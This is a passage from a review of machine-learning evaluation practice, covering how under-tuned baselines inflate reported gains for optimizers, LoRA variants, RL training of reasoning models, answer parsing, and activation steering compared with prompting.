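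Part of the advantage was real. AdamW scales the update to each weight separately, while Muon, Soap and two of the other optimizers multiply whole matrices of gradients together. These four beat every optimizer that works like AdamW on models of up to 520 million weights. Muon was the best of the four with up to four times the usual amount of data for a model's size, but Soap and Kron overtook it with eight times.

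The advantage had little practical value at 1.2 billion weights. With the most training data, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% on standard benchmarks and the Muon model averaged 66.98%. The 1.1-times speedup might nearly disappear if measured in time, since each step with a matrix-based optimizer can take up to 10% longer. Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights, but this prediction extrapolates to a model about six times larger than any they trained.

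Semenov and colleagues, who also benchmarked optimizers in 2025, found instead that Mars and another optimizer, AdEMAMix, did better than Muon. Wen's group thinks the main reason for the difference is batch size, the amount of text that a model processes before each update. Semenov's group did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, while Wen's used at least 0.4 million. Small batches make the updates noisier, and Mars and AdEMAMix are designed to reduce noise. If this explanation is right, both rankings could be correct for the batch sizes each group used.

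### Variants of LoRA

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so tuning a baseline should be easier, but it is still uncommon. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 papers that proposed improved versions of LoRA. Of these, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate, and only one considered the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

They then compared nine variants with the original LoRA, trying up to 16 learning rates that covered nearly four orders of magnitude. One of the variants, PiSSA, sets the small matrices at the start of training to match the most important components of the original weights. The original LoRA starts with one matrix random and the other at zero. These are the percentages of mathematics problems that Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, solved after fine-tuning with each method, averaged over three runs:

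| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

A paper that used only the lowest of these learning rates would report that PiSSA solves 50% more problems than LoRA. With only the highest learning rate, LoRA would lead by more than four points. LoRA's best score in the table is 20.5 and PiSSA's is 20.7, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

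Lee and colleagues attribute the different learning rates to the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Near a minimum, the loss in one direction is roughly ½λ*x*², where *x* is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes *x* to (1 − ηλ)*x*. If η is 1/λ, the step lands exactly on the minimum. If η is greater than 2/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last and training fails. So if one method starts where the curvature is ten times higher, it should need a learning rate about ten times lower.

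On Qwen3-0.6B, another small model, PiSSA's curvature at the start of training was about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. The relationship was looser for two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, which had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed a learning rate only 18 times lower.

With learning rates tuned, all ten methods came within 0.84 points of each other on mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B. On three larger models, with up to 13 billion weights, the study tested only four of the variants, and the best and worst methods differed by 0.4 to 1.8 points. When the rank was varied on Gemma-3-1B, the largest gap was 2.15 points. For comparison, the PiSSA paper had reported a gain of around 10% on school mathematics problems, and the paper introducing another variant, DoRA, had reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions.

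The small differences that remain may still be useful. DoRA beat LoRA by about one point at a rank of 8, on both mathematics and code. On Llama-2-7B, PiSSA still worked at a high learning rate that made the other methods fail on at least one task, which could help someone who can't do much tuning. Not every variant has been tested this way. The LoRA-One paper reported a gain of about 2% after trying a full range of learning rates, and Lee and colleagues name it as a possible exception to their conclusion. Lee and colleagues also kept some less important settings fixed, such as how the learning rate changes during training, so a variant that needs an unusual schedule could do better than their results suggest.

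### Rankings of linguistic ability

Arbitrary settings can change a ranking even when researchers have no method of their own to promote. Linguists, for example, train language models to study how people process language or to see which types of model learn grammatical patterns most easily. They often use a single configuration and treat the results as evidence about the type of model.

Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated three such studies in *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, varying the hyperparameters within a practical range. Modest changes altered some of the conclusions about what the models had learned, and could even reverse the ranking of the models. This can happen even when nobody has favoured one model over another, so it is a different problem from a neglected baseline. Ning and colleagues recommend reporting how performance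 varies across configurations, which would show readers whether a ranking depends on a particular configuration.

### Why these cases give no base rate

These studies may overstate how often published gains shrink under equal tuning, because researchers don't choose comparisons to rerun at random. They tend to pick fields where the claims look too good, where many methods have similar reported gains, or where they have already seen the baseline do better than its published results. A re-evaluation that overturns a popular result is also easier to publish than one that confirms it.

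This selection could have a large effect. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 published gains would vanish if the baseline were equally well tuned. Suppose also that researchers tend to suspect the right papers, so they rerun half of those 30 comparisons and a tenth of the other 70. They would rerun 22 comparisons, and 15 of the gains would vanish. The failure rate in the published re-evaluations would then be 68%, more than twice the true rate of 30%.

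People who rerun a comparison can also err in the baseline's favour. Someone who suspects that a new method is no better than an old one has less reason to keep looking for settings that suit the new one. Good re-evaluations guard against this by giving every method the same search, but researchers still have to choose the network, the batch size and the range of settings. Melis and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs.

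Lee and colleagues' count of LoRA papers is closer to a base rate, because they collected 54 of the 64 papers from major conferences and journals without first checking whether the results looked doubtful. But it measures how often authors fail to tune, and some of the gains in those papers may be real. To estimate how often gains vanish, researchers would have to draw papers at random from a field and tune the baseline in each one. That would take a lot of computing, since Lucic and colleagues needed almost seven years of computing time on a single graphics processor to compare GANs on four small datasets.

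## Can a baseline's score be taken from an earlier paper?

A team that needs a baseline score can copy the published number, run the original code, or reimplement the method from its description. All three have produced baselines that score far below what the method can do. Copying is sound if the earlier team scored the baseline the same way the new team scores its own method, and somebody had a reason to make the baseline as good as possible.

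### How each way goes wrong

A copied score depends on the evaluation that produced it. The earlier team may have used different test examples, a different prompt or a different program for finding the answer in a model's output. Similar benchmark names make such differences easy to miss. MATH has 5,000 test problems and MATH-500 has 500 of them, so a score on one can't replace a score on the other.

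Even a team's own old scores can go out of date. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, compared several versions of a multilingual language model, but a change to their evaluation software after August 2026 made it more lenient about exact matches. For comparisons spanning the change, they had to use a measure it did not affect.

Running the original code avoids much of the guesswork, but its default settings may be suited to data unlike yours. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on 50 images of each of ten kinds of object. Typical default settings gave about 46% accuracy and the best settings about 58%. The defaults came from work on large datasets, and this small one needed much stronger weight decay. Original code can also contain bugs, such as the incomplete shuffling in Sophia's code that distorted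 AdamW's best learning rate.

Teams that reimplement a method often find details missing from the published description. Brigato and colleagues could not work out one method's three loss functions from its paper, so they tested its network with an ordinary loss. The network did worse than the baseline on average, but they had not tested the whole method. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, point out that some methods work only if the user centres the data first, shuffles it or stops training early. People experienced with a method may not report such steps because they seem trivial, and newcomers may not know to try them.

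### Weak scores that spread

Rendle and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by rerunning old methods for predicting users' film ratings. Matrix factorization represents each user and each film as a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The table gives prediction errors on MovieLens 10M, a public collection of ratings, so lower is better.

| Method | Error in earlier papers | Error when rerun |
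|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, trained by gradient descent | 0.803 and 0.826 | 0.772 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.820 | 0.763 |
| Best newer method (MRMA) | 0.763 | not rerun |

The first row has two earlier scores because papers had listed what is essentially one method under two names. The Bayesian version, which had seemed one of the worst methods, tied with the best. Its error fell by 0.056, about three times the improvement from new methods between 2013 and 2017. Adding information about when people rated films and which films they had watched, an idea about ten years old, cut the error further, to 0.749.

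For the version trained by gradient descent, Rendle and colleagues tried only eight combinations of learning rate and penalty, chosen from settings that had worked in the Netflix Prize, an earlier contest in film recommendation. Knowing which settings to try therefore probably mattered more than the number of trials. One earlier paper had reported a standard deviation of just 0.0004 for the weak Bayesian baseline, so readers could not have detected the poor set-up from its error bars. Nobody reran the newer methods, which might also improve with more care.

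Once a weak baseline becomes customary, later papers can keep beating it without making progress. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem with a neural method called NCF, which researchers often treated as a strong baseline although it was often no better than fairly simple older techniques. Scores from one paper were also hard to reuse in another. To test a ranking, researchers mixed each item a user had chosen with 50, 100 or 1,000 others, and it is easier to rank the chosen item highly among 50 than among 1,000.

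Brigato and colleagues looked at both sides of the comparison. They tuned a standard image classifier and eight methods designed for small datasets, using 100 or 250 trials for each method on each of six datasets. For three of the methods, the original papers had used a similar enough set-up to compare scores. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Proposed method | Baseline in the original paper | Baseline after tuning | Change in the baseline | Change in the proposed method |
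|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep hybrid networks | 46.5 | 58.2 | +11.7 | about −0.5 |
| Harmonic networks | 52.2 | 58.2 | +6.0 | about −2 |
| Full convolution | 26.4 | 45.0 | +18.6 | about +5 |

As with the LSTM in the study by Melis and colleagues, the baselines gained much more than the proposed methods, which their inventors had probably already tuned. All three methods lost to the tuned baseline on these datasets. Full convolution also gained five points, however, so its inventors had probably not tuned it fully. The comparison is approximate because each paper used its own random sample of training images. Brigato and colleagues also used a slightly harder test set for the first two methods, which may explain why those methods' scores fell. Across all six datasets, harmonic networks still beat the baseline, by 68.7% to 67.9%, and the other seven methods scored below it.

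### When the baseline is the untrained model

In 2025 many papers claimed to improve language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning (RL), mostly on mathematics problems. In RL, the model's answers earn rewards, usually for being correct, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that earned high rewards. The baseline is the same model before this training. This baseline should be easy to get right, since the team already has the model and only needs to test it.

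Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that the test itself can change the score by as much as many of the claimed gains. They varied one part of the evaluation at a time, without any further training:

| What they changed | Largest difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 |
| Temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token | 15 |
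| Top-p, which limits the choice to the likeliest tokens | 8 |
| Hardware | 8 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 |

Small benchmarks are part of the problem. AIME'24, a set of math competition problems, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. The figure for software compares averages of only three runs on this benchmark, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

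Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models on the same hardware and software. They chose the best temperature and top-p for each model, and averaged ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a larger one, scored 28.7% on AIME'24. Other researchers had used RL to train the three Open-RS models from it, and had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the retest, these models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME'24, and none was significantly better than the starting model. DeepScaleR, which reached 37.0%, was the only RL model built on this starting model that clearly improved across the benchmarks.

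RL raised scores more for models that had not already learned from such reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, scored 64.3% on MATH-500. Three RL models built from it, LIMR, SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero, scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%. All three scored lower than the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions, which scored 82.9%.

### Seven disputed papers

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the baselines in seven popular RL papers with the official scores from Qwen's developers or the scores from Hochlehnert's group. In most of the papers, the reported baseline was much too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly. The two critiques are not fully independent, since Prabhu worked on both.

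One of the seven comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH-500 even with rewards that had nothing to do with the right answer. According to Graphcore Research's summary, the paper gave the untrained model's score as 49.4%, about 15 points below the 64.3% from Hochlehnert and colleagues. The last column below compares the trained models with the higher baseline.

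| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Score after training (%) | Lead over a 64.3% baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 | 75.9 | 11.6 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Random choice | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |

With the higher baseline, the gain from rewarding a boxed answer nearly disappears, while about half the gain from rewarding correct answers remains. The correction also weakens the paper's most surprising result, that random rewards gave three quarters of the gain from correct ones. They now give less than half.

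Another of the seven papers describes training the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example. The model's reported score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, according to Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the untrained model, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. The summary attributes the low baselines in the seven papers to evaluation choices, including temperatures close to zero, prompts without worked examples, and an answer format that the untrained model did not follow.

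It is also risky to copy a baseline score measured by one team and subtract it from a trained score measured by another. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique pointed out that a better test might raise the trained model's score by 15 points too, leaving the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that it would be best to retest every model in the same way, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The commenter concluded that the papers contained too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

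The retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues provide a check on the subtraction because they scored models the same way before and after training. LIMR, SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero gained between 12 and 15 points over Qwen2.5-Math-7B, close to the 13.9 points in the first row of the table. The subtraction therefore seems about right for rewards based on correct answers, although the training runs were different. There is no similar check for random or incorrect rewards.

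Shao and colleagues replied in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that their results held across several prompts. They also found that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text did better than the prompt from Hochlehnert's group, so 64.3% may be too low as well. The ICML 2026 abstract still reports a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards. But if placeholder text can add almost as much without any training, that gain is weak evidence that training with random rewards improved the model's reasoning.

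A base model may not have a single correct score. *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) notes that such a model only continues text plausibly, which may not mean answering correctly. For example, it might write a wrong answer and then explain, as a teacher might, why that answer is wrong. A scoring program that reads only the first answer letter would record this as a reasoning mistake.

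### How answer parsers create gains

Researchers can separate better answers from better formatting by saving the outputs and scoring them again. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, did this for models trained with RL on mathematics and then tested on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. The untrained models usually stated their answer in a sentence, while the trained ones more often put it in a box, as they had learned to do in mathematics. Lyu scored the same outputs from Qwen2.5-7B and its RL version on 500 science questions with several answer parsers, the programs that find the answer in a model's output:

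| Where the parser looks for the answer | Gain from RL (points) |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | 30.6 |
| In a box or in a clear statement such as "the answer is B" (Lyu's parser) | 9.8 |
| In a box, then for any letter in the text | 1.0 |
| On a line starting "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Across four pairs of models with 7 billion weights, the average gain was 22.5 points with parsers taken from public code and 4.0 points with Lyu's. By this measure, 82% of the gain came from format. When language models read a sample of the answers instead, the share was 77%. For a pair with 32 billion weights, it was only about 2%, because the untrained model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu used new prompts and combined parsers with benchmarks in new ways, so these percentages do not apply directly to any published gain.

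Format made almost no difference on MATH-500 in Lyu's tests, since both the trained and untrained models boxed nearly all their answers. But Raj and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights that boxed only 55% of its answers before training and 92% after. Its score on the full MATH set rose from 49% to 85%, while accuracy among the boxed answers barely changed, from 91% to 93%. They attribute 95% of the gain to the increase in boxing, but they did not check how many of the unboxed answers were right, so they can't tell how much of the gain was only formatting.

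### When copying is the better choice

Copying a baseline's score takes almost no work, while rerunning the baseline can mean training a large model again. Copying also protects against a team that runs a rival method badly, whether on purpose or through lack of interest. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists it as a pitfall that researchers usually rescore competing methods themselves while testing the one they prefer. They have no control over how a copied score was produced, although they can still choose which one to copy.

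Rendle and colleagues go further and argue that the field should discourage authors from running baselines from scratch. They would rather see comparisons with scores that many people have worked to improve on standard benchmarks. In the Netflix Prize, published errors for plain matrix factorization fell from about 0.94 to 0.90 as teams kept refining it. The later scores come from a slightly easier test set, but that accounts for less than 0.01 of the difference. Teams had a reason to refine the method because the prize rewarded a low error however they achieved it.

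However, a standard benchmark is not enough to make a copied score trustworthy. MovieLens 10M had one too, but its baselines stayed weak for years because researchers got little credit for improving an old method. A copied score is therefore most trustworthy when people who wanted the baseline to do well, such as its inventors or prize contestants, have worked on it. If several scores exist for the same method and evaluation, the new team should copy the best one.

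The new method also has to be evaluated in the same way as the copied baseline, with the same test examples and metric and, for a language model, the same prompt, decoding settings, token limit and answer parser. If the earlier paper does not give these details, the team can't know whether the scores are comparable. The difference between the two scores should also be larger than the variation between runs and between computers. On a benchmark as small as AIME'24, many claims based on one run fail this test.

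### Reproduce the old score first

Often the new method needs a new dataset or a new model, and no published baseline score exists for it. The team then has to run the baseline itself, and it can check its version before relying on it:

1. Run the baseline in the setting of its best published score, with the same data split, model version, prompt, decoding settings and answer parser.
2. Compare the two scores, allowing for random variation. If the new score is clearly lower, find out why before going any further.
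3. Move the baseline to the new setting and tune it again there, with the same care as the new method.
4. Report the reproduced score beside the published one, so that readers can see how close they are.

The allowance in the second step depends on the number of runs. On AIME'24, the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. With that much variation, two averages of ten runs would differ by less than about 4 points 95% of the time, and two single runs by less than about 13. Different hardware could increase these differences.

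For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the check would have meant evaluating the model on only 500 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues had reported 64.3%, and Chandak and colleagues noted in the discussion that two other papers had reported 63.6% and 64.8%. A team that measured 49.4% could have seen that something was wrong with its test before it trained anything.

A matching score shows that the team can run the baseline as well as the earlier team did, but both may have run it badly. Anyone who reproduced the old MovieLens error of 0.820 would have passed the check, even though the same baseline could reach an error of 0.763. The first step therefore uses the best published score, and the third requires new tuning. A team also has to confirm that it is testing the right model. Raj and colleagues report that using the wrong earlier version of their model as the baseline made a gain of 1.46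 points on AIME 2025 look like 40 points, and matching scores did not reveal the mistake.

If the team can't reproduce the baseline's published score, it can test its new method in the baseline's original setting and compare the result with the published score. This doesn't show which method is better in the new setting, but it avoids claiming a win over a baseline that the team may not have run properly.

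## Does activation steering beat prompting when both get the same effort?

In published comparisons, simple steering vectors usually do worse than a single prompt, even after a search for the best steering strength. Some newer steering methods match or beat prompting, but those comparisons used the best of many steering configurations against one or a handful of untuned prompts. Several of the wins are small enough that an equally thorough search for a good prompt could reverse them.

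### What each side can tune

To steer a model, an experimenter has to choose the layer, the steering coefficient, which tokens' activations to change, and how to build the vector. To prompt it, they have to choose the wording, any worked examples, and where to put the prompt, such as once at the start of the conversation or before every question. An automatic optimizer such as DSPy can search over many of these prompt choices. They can matter a lot. For example, meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500.

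Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually full steering search in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They steered three models with 8 or 9 billion weights towards five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. For each behaviour and model, they did 110 runs, trying five coefficients at each of 22 layers. Each run tests one configuration on all the validation questions. Testing a prompt on the same questions takes about as much computing, so an equal search would try 110 prompts for each behaviour and model.

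They also found that most of the steering search was unnecessary. Before steering anything, they ranked the layers by how well each one separates training examples that show the behaviour from examples that don't. At each layer, they projected the activations onto the line that joins the two groups' averages, and computed

*d*′ = |*m*<sub>+</sub> − *m*<sub>−</sub>| / √(½(*s*<sub>+</sub>² + *s*<sub>−</sub>²))

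Here *m*<sub>+</sub> and *m*<sub>−</sub> are the two groups' average positions on the line, and *s*<sub>+</sub>² and *s*<sub>−</sub>² are the variances of the positions within each group. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, *d*′ is 4. The calculation uses only the activations already used to compute the steering vector, so it needs no extra runs of the model.

On multiple-choice questions, Hundia and colleagues recovered a median of 97% of the best improvement by searching only the three layers with the highest *d*′, which took 15 runs instead of 110. Searching only the highest layer took five runs and recovered 83%. Matching the three-layer search would require trying only 15 prompts, which a language model can write in a minute.

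When the models wrote free text, the result depended on which tokens' activations went into the vector. The top three layers recovered a median of 100% of the best improvement with an average over the whole response, but 90% with only the last token, which also produced weaker vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best score for inducing hallucination was 0.98 out of 1 with the average and 0.39 with the last token, although both vectors got the full search. Trying all three of the study's vector constructions would take 330 runs.

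The test sets were small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 open-ended ones per behaviour. At 80% accuracy, 50 questions give a standard error of nearly six percentage points, so the medians are more trustworthy than any single comparison. The study also doesn't show whether steering beats prompting. Hundia and colleagues could have tested the prompts they used to make the open-ended training examples, which told each model to show a behaviour or its opposite, but their main results don't include scores for those prompts.

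### One prompt against 14 strengths

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) directly compared steering with prompting in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that later papers often reuse. They used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and steered each at two fixed layers. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". The model had to follow an ordinary instruction and include the concept in its answer.

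The language model GPT-4o-mini gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it contains the concept, relates to the instruction, and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, 3/(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*), or zero if any rating is zero. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

For every concept, Wu and colleagues ran each steering method at 14 strengths on ten instructions. They chose the strength that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote one prompt per concept, and they reported that prompt's score without any selection.

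The table includes two forms of fine-tuning besides LoRA and steering. LoReFT trains small low-rank changes to the activations instead of the weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

| Model and layer | Prompt | LoReFT | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference in means | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
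| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

Prompting won by a wide margin on average, even though steering got 14 trials per concept and prompting got one. Trying more prompts would probably have widened the margin, because prompting scored only 0.894 out of 2 and had room to improve.

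Wu and colleagues also held steering back by not searching over layers. The layer matters, since difference in means scored twice as high at layer 20 of the 9B model as at layer 31. But even the layer 20 score would have to more than triple to match the prompt, which seems too much to expect from a change of layer. ReFT-r1 scored only 0.065 below the prompt at layer 10 of the 2B model, and a better layer might have closed that gap.

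The training settings were also poorly suited to steering. To save computing, Wu and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by how well each vector detected concepts in text, not by how well it steered. A vector that detects concepts well can still steer badly. Linear probes, for example, were among the best detectors in the study but scored only 0.098 at steering. Choosing a steering strength from only five answers per setting is also noisy, so some concepts probably got one that worked much worse than the best of the 14.

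### Better features and easier concepts

The SAE results depend on the feature used for each concept. AxBench used the published labels, which describe the text that activates a feature. A feature that activates when a model reads about dogs won't necessarily make the model write about dogs. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the feature that best classified their training examples, the average score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

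Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if the experimenter selects the right features. They proposed an output score to estimate in advance how well a feature will steer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used this score in a rebuttal of the AxBench result. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, where users tag posts with topics such as baseball. They looked for features whose activity predicted a tag, dropped those with low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each site.

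For each pair, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions. They chose the strength on three quarters of the instructions, scored it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. On several sites, the SAE features came close to LoRA's AxBench score but stayed below prompting's.

Jørgensen and Hansen present the separate strength for each feature as an improvement because they wrongly describe AxBench as using one strength for all features. Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength "independently for every concept", so the higher scores must come mainly from something else. A control in the rebuttal supports this. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their published labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench.

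The choice of features seems to help, since the selected features steered better than random ones even under their old labels. The output score helped only a little, so most of the benefit came from matching features to tags.

The new concepts were also easier. "Baseball" is a simpler target than a typical AxBench concept such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities", and prompting scored higher on the new concepts too. Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on them, so they compared SAE scores on simple concepts with a LoRA score on harder ones. This makes the claim that SAEs nearly match LoRA weak.

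The comparison with prompting is better because both methods had the same concepts and instructions. But it favoured the SAEs, since Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts that some feature represents well, and a developer may need a behaviour that no feature represents well. Prompting still did better, even though the prompt wasn't tuned.

### How much the vector matters

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses AxBench to test other ways of building a vector. The methods in the first four rows below all add a fixed vector, multiplied by a coefficient, at layer 20. They differ mainly in how they build the vector.

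| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector trained to make the wanted answers likelier (Wu and colleagues) | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Difference in means (Wu and colleagues) | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained to make the wanted answers likelier (Heyman and Vandeputte) | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Vector trained to copy a prompt's effect on the activations (Heyman and Vandeputte) | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One prompt (Wu and colleagues) | 0.731 | 1.075 |

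Both teams trained a vector to make the wanted answers more likely, yet one scored 0.024 on the 9B model and the other 0.633. The idea is nearly the same, so the low score probably reflects the set-up. One possible cause is the range of strengths Wu and colleagues used. They multiplied each of the 14 factors by the vector's largest activation. Unlike their other vectors, this one had no fixed length, so all 14 strengths may have been far from a good one.

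Heyman and Vandeputte's strongest method, A-PSR, adjusts activations at every layer. They noticed that a prompt changes the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, so they trained A-PSR to reproduce the prompt's effect by varying its strength at each token. A-PSR scored 0.871 to the prompt's 0.731 on the 2B model, and 1.120 to 1.075 on the 9B model. On the 2B model, though, its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

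Heyman and Vandeputte copied the prompting baseline's scores from AxBench. This was reasonable because they used the same concepts and evaluation code, but nobody had tried to make AxBench's prompts as good as possible. A-PSR learns from prompted examples, so better prompts might raise both its score and the baseline's.

Another approach is to clean up the vector. If most of the training texts about fishing are also recipes, the difference in means will push the model towards recipes as well. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, remove such side effects with some linear algebra. They start from the difference between the average activation for the target concept and the average over all concepts. Then they form the matrix

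*A* = *S*<sub>target</sub> − *r* *S*<sub>others</sub>

*S*<sub>target</sub> describes how the target's activations spread around the overall average, and *S*<sub>others</sub> describes the same for a typical other concept. The method, CCS, projects the difference onto the *k* leading eigenvectors of *A*, which keeps directions distinctive of the target. Besides the layer and the strength, CCS has two hyperparameters, the weight *r* and the number of directions *k*.

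Xenos and colleagues tested it on three models. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, where AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100:

| Test | No steering | Prompt | Difference in means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
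| Emotions | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

Prompting won on AxBench with all three models, and CCS won on the other three tests. The narrowest win was on personality traits with Qwen3-8B, where CCS scored 86.3 and prompting scored 85.8.

Tuning was uneven even between the steering methods. Xenos and colleagues tried 11 strengths per concept for difference in means. For CCS, they tried the same 11 strengths and also searched over *k* and *r*. Across the AxBench concepts, they selected six different values of *k* and 14 of *r*. If they tried every combination of these values at every strength, CCS had 924 configurations per concept.

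They also report CCS with *k* fixed at 32 and *r* at 1, which leaves only the 11 strengths to search. This version scored 0.70 on AxBench with Gemma-2-9B. CCS's lead over difference in means was 0.22 with equal tuning and 0.36 with the larger search, so the extra search accounts for about two fifths of the reported gain.

The AxBench scores for steering also include some luck. Xenos and colleagues chose *k* and *r* by cross-validation, but they chose the steering strength by taking the highest score. With only ten instructions per concept, every steering method benefits somewhat from the winner's curse, while the prompt doesn't because it was tried only once.

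### Lost fluency as a cost

A large enough steering coefficient will bring almost any concept into the text, but raising it eventually makes the text incoherent. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model towards China and asked it about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended the Forbidden City. They call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage". A comparison of how strongly two methods induce a behaviour is therefore fair only if the answers are equally good in other ways.

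AxBench combines the three ratings into one score, which is low for gibberish but can miss subtler harm. The judge checks only whether an answer is on the same topic as the instruction, not whether it is correct, so a steered model could get worse at arithmetic without losing any points.

Heyman and Vandeputte took a stricter approach when they steered models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For each method, they searched for the coefficient that made the answers as coherent as the prompted ones, as rated by a language model, and then compared how strongly the traits appeared. They also made the comparison at a coherence of 80 out of 100. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are:

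| Method | Trait score at a coherence of 80 | Trait score at the prompt's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| A-PSR | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | – | 71.6 |

When coherence is matched, difference in means scores less than half as much as the prompt, although it leads by three points, 74.8 to 71.6, when coherence is ignored. A-PSR still beats the prompt by 12 points with coherence matched. On two Llama models, it won by only about one point (92.5 to 91.5 and 96.4 to 95.7).

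In their tests of personality and emotion, Xenos and colleagues instead reported the strongest effect for which fluency and relevance to the task both stayed above a threshold of 85 out of 100. A threshold favours steering, because the experimenter can raise the steering coefficient until quality has almost fallen to 85, but can't adjust a fixed prompt in the same way.

The choice of threshold changes the result for personality traits. At a threshold of 85, CCS raised the score by an average of 29% over the unsteered models. At 90, its average gain was 17%, compared with 18% for difference in means and 25% for another method, Linear-AcT. The prompt's scores work out to an average gain of 18%, so CCS has no lead over prompting at 90 if the prompted answers also pass that threshold.

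Papers could report the trade-off better by plotting the strength of the behaviour against answer quality, with one point for each steering coefficient and each prompt. Readers could then compare the methods at whatever quality they need. For a model in general use, the quality measure should include accuracy on ordinary tasks as well as fluency.

### An equal search for the prompt

None of these studies gave prompting the same search as steering:

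| Study | Steering configurations per behaviour | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
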